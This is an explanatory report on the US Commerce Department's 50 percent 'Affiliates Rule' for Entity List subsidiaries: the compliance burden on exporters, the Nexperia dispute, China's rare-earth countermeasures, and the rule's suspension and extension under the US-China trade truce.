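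### Were companies already doing this for OFAC?

BIS responded to concerns about cost by saying that companies should already have been tracing ownership to comply with OFAC's 50 percent rule. This is partly right, because most of the owners an exporter had to look for were already subject to OFAC's rule. The chip association counted more than 13,000 sanctioned parties whose affiliates the new rule covered, compared with just over 3,000 parties on the Entity List and 400 on the Military End-User List. A company that had its customers' full ownership records could check them against two more lists fairly easily.

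Some of industry's complaints also apply to OFAC's older rule. The chip association said screening tools were unlikely to show companies that several listed parties owned jointly. But OFAC's rule also combines different owners' stakes, so a tool that couldn't do so was already weak. The new requirement was to combine stakes across BIS's lists as well.

BIS's argument is much weaker for companies that had little reason to trace ownership before. These include many foreign companies that resell American parts or build them into products, since OFAC's rule mainly binds Americans. The chip association expected many such firms to redesign their products without American parts instead of checking every customer. Smaller American exporters were also less likely to have a screening system that checked more than names. About 80 percent of the Consumer Technology Association's 1,200 or so members are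 start-ups or small and mid-sized companies.

Exporters also had difficulty checking ownership in China, whose companies make up a large share of the Entity List. BIS itself warned of opaque ownership and poor access to records in some countries. The National Foreign Trade Council said that taking business records out of a country to support a license application could expose Americans to legal trouble there. The chip association warned that some governments might treat ownership research as espionage. The data companies did not solve the problem, because they used different sources and could reach different answers about the same customer.

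Even companies with good systems had no time to adapt them. Gibson Dunn pointed out that exporters were strictly liable from the day the rule took effect, which was also the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it. Goods already on their way could continue if they arrived by October 29, and the temporary general license covered some other sales. In one version of its press release, BIS (2025) wrote that the restrictions would generally take effect after 60 days, but in another it wrote that they were effective immediately. An exporter who relied on the first version could have broken the rule for the entire 42 days it was in force.

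### Nexperia

The best-known company the rule covered is Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that cars use in large numbers. It belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. The listing did not extend to Nexperia until the Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025.

American officials had already told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly need to replace its Chinese chief executive to qualify for an exemption, according to Amsterdam court papers. On September 30, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive in early October. The Dutch government said it had acted because of mismanagement and the risk of losing technology and production capacity, and denied acting under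 American pressure.

On October 4, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. Later that month, Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending the Dongguan plant wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. In November, after the trade truce, China began allowing exports again and the Dutch minister suspended the emergency order, but the court's measures stayed in place.

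The shortage resulted directly from China's export ban and then the wafer cutoff, not from the rule, which restricted what Nexperia could buy rather than what it could sell. The temporary general license also still allowed shipments to its sites in the Netherlands. The rule may well have influenced when the Dutch government acted, since Nexperia had a strong reason to distance itself from Wingtech before the restrictions began to hurt. But the government also had its own complaints about how Wingtech ran the company, and the dispute has continued for more than a year since BIS suspended the rule, so something else is keeping it going.

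Nexperia has by now largely split up, and *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) describes increasingly separate Chinese and European supply chains. Less than 11 months after losing its wafer supply, Nexperia's Chinese business was mass-producing on larger, 12-inch wafers, according to its top executive in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they set up a competing supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries left Nexperia with $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, more than half its annual revenue of $2.04 billion (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing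 control of Chinese units*).

The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are looking for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). They may offer a majority or minority stake. If the Affiliates Rule returned, it would cover Nexperia unless more than half of the company had been sold to unlisted investors.

### Compliance during the suspension

The suspension removed Red Flag 29 along with the ownership test, but exporters still have to check names against the Entity List, which includes many subsidiaries that BIS has listed individually. OFAC's 50 percent rule still applies, as does the ban on knowingly supplying a listed company through a front. Trade groups had asked for the suspension to be backdated, but it was not, so exporters have good reason to keep their records from the 42 days the rule was in force.

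Companies have had far longer to prepare than any of the trade groups requested, but they don't know what they are preparing for. Nine months into the suspension, Business Software Alliance's *Request for Meeting Regarding the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) asked whether BIS meant to bring the rule back unchanged, revise it or delay it again. The alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, said that BIS has to issue detailed guidance, then data companies have to identify the affiliates, then screening vendors have to add them to their products, and then exporters have to install and test the results, so a delay at any step holds up the rest. The alliance also asked for an exception or a later start for subsidiaries registered in a group of countries that includes many US allies.

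The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension in a notice scheduled for publication on November 9, 2026, the day the suspension was due to end. The extension gave exporters another 62 days, about the minimum the chip association had originally wanted.

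## Why the rule was suspended, and who objected

The Trump administration suspended the rule for a year in return for China delaying its new export controls on rare earths, metals used in cars, smartphones and weapons, for the same period. China does roughly 70 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of the processing, according to Kharon (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the exchange on television on October 30, 2025, the day President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea. Whether it was a good bargain depends partly on whether China would have imposed those controls without the rule.

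### From Geneva to the tariff threat

The two countries had kept a truce in their tariff war since May 2025, when Bessent met his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, in Geneva. That deal didn't cover export controls. Within weeks, Washington accused China of holding back rare earths and restricted exports of chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane to pressure Beijing. At talks in London in June, it offered to lift at least some of these restrictions in exchange for rare earth shipments. By then the administration had drafted a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, and officials were debating how to time it without disrupting the talks, according to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a reprinted Bloomberg report.

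BIS released the rule at an awkward time, on September 29. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump and Xi had spoken by phone and agreed to meet, according to Lipsky (2025) in *As the trade war resumes, China may be keeping one eye*. After talks in Madrid that month, Bessent had also apparently promised that the United States would add no new technology restrictions. Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50% Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule”* asked whether American agencies were working at cross-purposes.

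It is still unclear who approved the date. Bloomberg reported in June that Commerce imposed some of that spring's restrictions without telling agencies that usually take part, but this doesn't show that it did so again in September. A government shutdown was also about to begin (Transport Topics, *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*, 2025), which may have hurried BIS.

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) condemned the rule about an hour after its release. The ministry's spokesperson called the rule "extremely egregious" and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Geopolitechs's translation of the statement.

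On October 9, MOFCOM announced new controls in six notices, covering rare earths, lithium batteries and synthetic diamond. The broadest, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied to trade between other countries. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license to ship certain magnet materials abroad if controlled rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A Japanese manufacturer, for example, could have needed Beijing's permission to supply a German carmaker. China had never used its export controls this way, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* (2025).

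The notice also had its own 50 percent ownership test. MOFCOM would normally refuse a license if the importer or end user was on China's export control list or watch list, or if companies on those lists owned half or more of it. White & Case calls the test a direct response to the American rule, though it was much narrower. It seems to have applied only to the items in the notice, and China had not published a watch list. It also affected only how MOFCOM would decide applications, whereas the American rule made exporters apply for licenses they had not needed before.

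The next day, Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and said he might cancel the meeting with Xi. Two days later he told the public not to worry about China.

### Did the rule provoke China's controls?

MOFCOM presented its controls partly as a way to prevent diversion and partly as a response to the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). It also complained of a series of new US restrictions in the 20 days after the Madrid talks, including the blacklisting of several Chinese companies. China Services Info's *Ministry reaffirms stance on rare earth export controls* reports that MOFCOM said it had notified Washington before its controls took effect, which would fit either side's account.

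Bessent rejected the Chinese explanation, telling CNBC on October 15 that China had meant to act "all along". As evidence, he said that Li Chenggang, China's chief trade negotiator, had threatened in August to "unleash chaos on the global system" if the United States went ahead with higher port fees on Chinese ships (Lawder and Shalal, *Greer, Bessent blast China’s rare earths curbs, urge Beijing not to implement*). This is one negotiator's account of another, and Bessent also called Li "unhinged" (The Washington Times, 2025). Even if the account is accurate, a threat to retaliate over port fees does not show that China would have acted unprovoked.

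The six notices give some support to Bessent's view. They contain technical lists of controlled materials and equipment, along with a model compliance statement for foreign exporters to give their customers. MOFCOM is very unlikely to have written all of this in the ten days after September 29. But it could easily have added the ownership test late, because the test is a separate provision in only one of the notices. The US rule probably influenced the timing of China's controls and inspired the ownership test, more than it caused the controls themselves.

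Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests another reason for the timing. The Supreme Court was due to hear a case in early November, within days of the planned summit, on Trump's power to impose tariffs. Beijing may have thought his tariff threats were about to lose some of their force. Lipsky also thinks Beijing saw the rule as a breach of the spirit of the Geneva agreement, and both explanations could be true.

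### What each side gave

The two governments issued separate summaries of the Busan deal instead of a joint text. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025) describes the summaries as generally consistent. The White House published its summary as a fact sheet on November 1.

The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year from November 10. It also extended a pause on some of Trump's tariffs for a year, dropped the threatened 100 percent tariff, and suspended its investigation of China's shipping and shipbuilding industries. China suspended the October 9 controls for a year and paused its countermeasures to the shipping investigation. According to Trump, China also agreed to resume buying American soybeans. It agreed to reduce the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, and Washington lowered tariffs in return.

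The summaries were least clear about China's older controls. The White House announced that China would issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to benefit American users and their suppliers. According to Fortune (2025), it said this effectively removed controls dating from April 2025 and October 2022. MOFCOM's statement on the exchange mentioned only the October 9 measures, and Kharon concluded that the April controls did not appear to be covered. The difference mattered to manufacturers because China's existing licensing system had caused shortages at Ford factories in Michigan that June. General licenses would make supplies easier to get, but China would keep the system and could tighten it again.

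In a further concession that November, China suspended a rule under which it refused, in principle, to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

### A suspension that ends by itself

BIS carried out its side of the deal with a "stay", which suspends a regulation until a set date without repealing it. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), BIS removed all the rule's changes to the EAR on November 10, 2025, and scheduled the same changes to return on November 10, 2026. Under the stay, the ownership test returns automatically unless BIS acts to prevent it, whereas after a repeal BIS would have had to issue a new rule to restore the test.

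Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that the White House framed the suspension as part of an arrangement with China. But BIS suspended the rule for listed parties from every country. Russian firms, whose subsidiaries made up a large share of those Kharon had counted, therefore gained the same relief, although Russia had conceded nothing in return. Other US restrictions on trade with Russia stayed in place.

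BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule when it issued the stay, and the law did not require it to. It promised to consider them in later rulemakings. As a result, the rule that would return after the stay is the original version, without any of the changes exporters requested. BIS also said it would use the year to keep evaluating the national security and foreign policy interests at stake, but it announced no conclusions when the year ended.

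By then Trump and Xi had met twice more, in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. Bessent announced a short extension of the truce on September 23. BIS applied the extension to the rule in a notice published on November 9 and again left the comments for later. The notice is slightly ambiguous about the new deadline. BIS extends the suspension "through" January 10, 2027, in the summary but "until" January 10 in the formal statement of dates. An exporter planning a shipment that day should assume the rule may already be back in effect.

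China also announced on November 9 that it would continue to suspend certain trade measures. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) describes this as effectively a two-month extension. On November 24, China separately extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban. That suspension now lasts until January 27, 2027 (Wang, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026), so it could outlast the American one by more than two weeks.

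Washington has introduced other export controls despite the truce. On November 15, 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury and is the official most closely identified with the truce, was apparently willing to risk some friction over chips.

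The Shenzhen meeting, held during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, lasted about an hour and left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks it is much easier to show results on farm trade. A new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting on November 13. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, their last planned meeting before the January deadline.

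### Should a security control be for sale?

Eight Democratic senators, including Ron Wyden, Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Trump two days after the suspension began. In the letter, published by Senator Wyden's office (2025), they objected that Trump had turned export controls into "a chip to bargain away" and had received only a temporary truce in a trade war he had started. They warned that blacklisted firms would have a year to restructure. They also complained on behalf of exporters, who had started preparing for a demanding rule before it was suspended.

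The letter overstates what the suspension allowed, because its estimate of 20,000 newly freed Chinese affiliates includes defunct companies and because separate controls still apply to the most advanced chips. But the objection to bargaining doesn't depend on how many companies the rule covered.

The objection to bargaining over export controls also predates the rule. After the London talks, Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a former National Security Council official, wrote that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls". He expected China and others to keep pushing. Gertz had no strong view on whether the particular controls then under discussion were important for security, but he worried about the precedent. Transport Topics points to an earlier precedent from 2018, when Trump lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at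 Xi's personal request.

In a July 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) made the argument about chip controls on legal grounds (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They quoted the purposes Congress has set for export controls, which include limiting other countries' military potential. But the same passage also allows controls that significantly further American foreign policy, so an administration could argue that it has room to relax a control for diplomatic reasons.

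Some critics worried that a year's pause would make the rule useless by the time it returned. Saif Khan, a technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, said the delay could greatly reduce the rule's security benefits. Nazak Nikakhtar, who served at Commerce in Trump's first term, told Reuters that Chinese firms might use the time to reorganize their holdings. SMEE may be an example, as it began selling two subsidiaries to its spin-off a month after the suspension started.

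Dan Fisher-Owens, a trade lawyer, thought the suspension would change less than this. He told Reuters that American companies might remain wary of the affected affiliates because the rule could come back. If so, the rule kept some of its deterrent effect while suspended, though that effect presumably weakens with every extension.

Bessent defended the exchange as a way to protect supply chains well beyond the United States. "It was China versus the world," he said, and Washington had won a year's pause in return for "some things that the Chinese wanted". The exchange could also be defended more directly on security grounds. Under Notice 61, MOFCOM would normally have refused licenses for foreign military users, so the controls threatened the supply of materials for American weapons. On this argument, Washington gave up one security measure partly to protect that supply, not only to sell soybeans.

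How much the United States gained still depends on why China imposed its controls. If China was retaliating for the rule, Washington suspended the rule only to end a problem the rule had caused. If China had planned the controls all along, as Bessent maintains, the suspension won a year's relief from controls that were coming anyway. His version makes the deal look better and the September release of the rule look less like a blunder. China had probably prepared most of its package in advance, so he has a reasonable case that the exchange was worth something. But China can still reimpose the controls, and it has now seen that doing so can get an American restriction lifted.

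The law firm Squire Patton Boggs saw the suspension as a possible bargaining tool. BIS had written that the suspension would end "absent a future extension", and the firm's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) warned that the agency could also bring the rule back early with a short notice if China failed to keep its promises. This gives the United States leverage, but China has the same kind of leverage because its own suspensions also expire.

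Exporters were mostly relieved. Transport Topics reported that technology companies welcomed a reprieve from what they saw as a huge compliance burden. MOFCOM got less than it had demanded in September, when it told Washington to "immediately correct" the rule. In its statement after Busan, MOFCOM listed the two suspensions together and did not claim that the United States had abandoned the ownership test.

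### Bills to make the test permanent

Republican committee chairmen in the House had praised the rule when BIS issued it. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the committee was working to write it into law, according to its *Chairman Mast, Colleagues Commend Trump Administration's Closure of BIS Loophole*. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs President Trump's Subsidiaries Export Controls Policy*, chairman John Moolenaar credited Trump with "putting America first." Praising the rule as Trump's achievement made it awkward to criticize him for suspending it six weeks later. Moolenaar had not commented on the suspension when Squire Patton Boggs wrote about it that November.

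Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, went further than his colleagues. On November 20, 2025, ten days into the suspension, he told a House subcommittee hearing that he was developing legislation to restrict companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Fortnam (2025), in *Rep. McCaul plans legislation to create ‘50 percent’ Entity List rule*, points out that he did not mention the BIS rule. A statute could prevent a president from giving up the 50 percent test in trade negotiations, depending on how much discretion Congress left to BIS.

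The 50 percent test still seems to exist only as a regulation. When BIS extended the suspension in November 2026, it relied on the general export control law of 2018 and cited no newer statute on affiliates. Any bill from the current Congress will lapse in early January unless it passes by then. The eight senators who protested are Democrats, and their party won control of the next Congress in the November midterms, so it will decide whether to take up such a bill.
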